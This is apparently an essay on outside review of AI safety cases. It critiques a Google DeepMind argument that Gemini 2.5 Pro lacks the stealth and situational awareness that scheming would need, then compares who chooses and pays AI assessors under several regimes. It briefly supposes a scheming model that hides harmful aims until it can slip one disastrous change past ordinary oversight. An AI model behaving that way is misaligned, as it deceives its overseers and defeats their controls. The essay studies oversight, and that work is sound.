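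The safety case has two main steps. The first is that, to be dangerous, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. The second is that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If the first step is wrong, the test results are much weaker evidence of safety, because a model could fail the stealth test and still be dangerous.

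The reviewers looked for severe harm that hadn't required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change had passed through ordinary controls.

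The reviewers counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm, so Knight Capital's loss falls short of their threshold. That loss and the CrowdStrike incident were both accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that a model with harmful aims would have to hide them until someone gave it the chance to make such a change. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous action, which the safety case had treated as very unlikely without exceptional stealth.

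The safety case also stated that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and described the evidence as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument from past experience, with no worked examples. Colleagues may let a claim like this pass because it sounds right to all of them.

Other problems concerned what the safety case covered. It didn't define severe harm. It applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the model came with tools and long-term memory. The reviewers also wanted to know what would make the safety case expire, since it relied on the model lacking certain abilities and the company was working to improve some of them.

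None of this shows that anyone slanted a report, and the gaps look more like a result of the inside view. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit, and Google DeepMind published it along with its tests, which made the criticism possible. It is unclear whether executives used the safety case to decide on deployment or it was only research.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond an early clarification and a chance for the company to comment on a draft, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. Reviewers using this method can find weak arguments, but not bad test results that the company left out. An embedded assessor with full test records might find those results, but might also come to share the developer's assumptions after months in the same office. Both kinds of review are worth having, and the outside review, which takes less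 work, took only about four months of one person's time.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

In Gujarat, the reform worked by taking control of the auditor away from the factory. Most arrangements for AI leave much of that control with the developer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory |
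| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Not the factory |
| OpenAI's programme | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies compute; Transluce takes no fee | OpenAI can decline to renew |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| US SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Presumably the government | Presumably the government |

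Charnock and colleagues list SB 315, a 2026 Illinois measure, and the EU Code among existing regulatory requirements. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its rules. Developers must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. A required annual audit improves on a voluntary one because the developer can't simply stop having it. But the developer can apparently replace an auditor it finds too strict, and an overly optimistic risk report may still pass a compliance audit if it follows every rule.

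Developers that sign the voluntary EU Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, but they can choose those evaluators themselves.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for business, though some might hope for a job there later. Their presence wouldn't guarantee accurate reports, since the banks that understated their risks also had government supervisors.

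Letting a developer choose its assessor can make reports optimistic even if every assessor is honest. If a developer learns which assessor is most lenient and hires it, the selection effect is the same as when executives rely on the most reassuring of several analysts. Choosing the assessor at random would remove that bias, though any single estimate could still be far off. There is no sign that OpenAI chose its assessors for leniency, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, calls them good picks.

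Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Developers could, for example, pay into a central pool like Gujarat's, and the accrediting body could assign assessors and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

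Random assignment would be harder to use with AI developers because few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many audit firms. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies before this programme, and METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic. A random draw from such a small group would often select an assessor who already knows the developer well and expects to work with it again.
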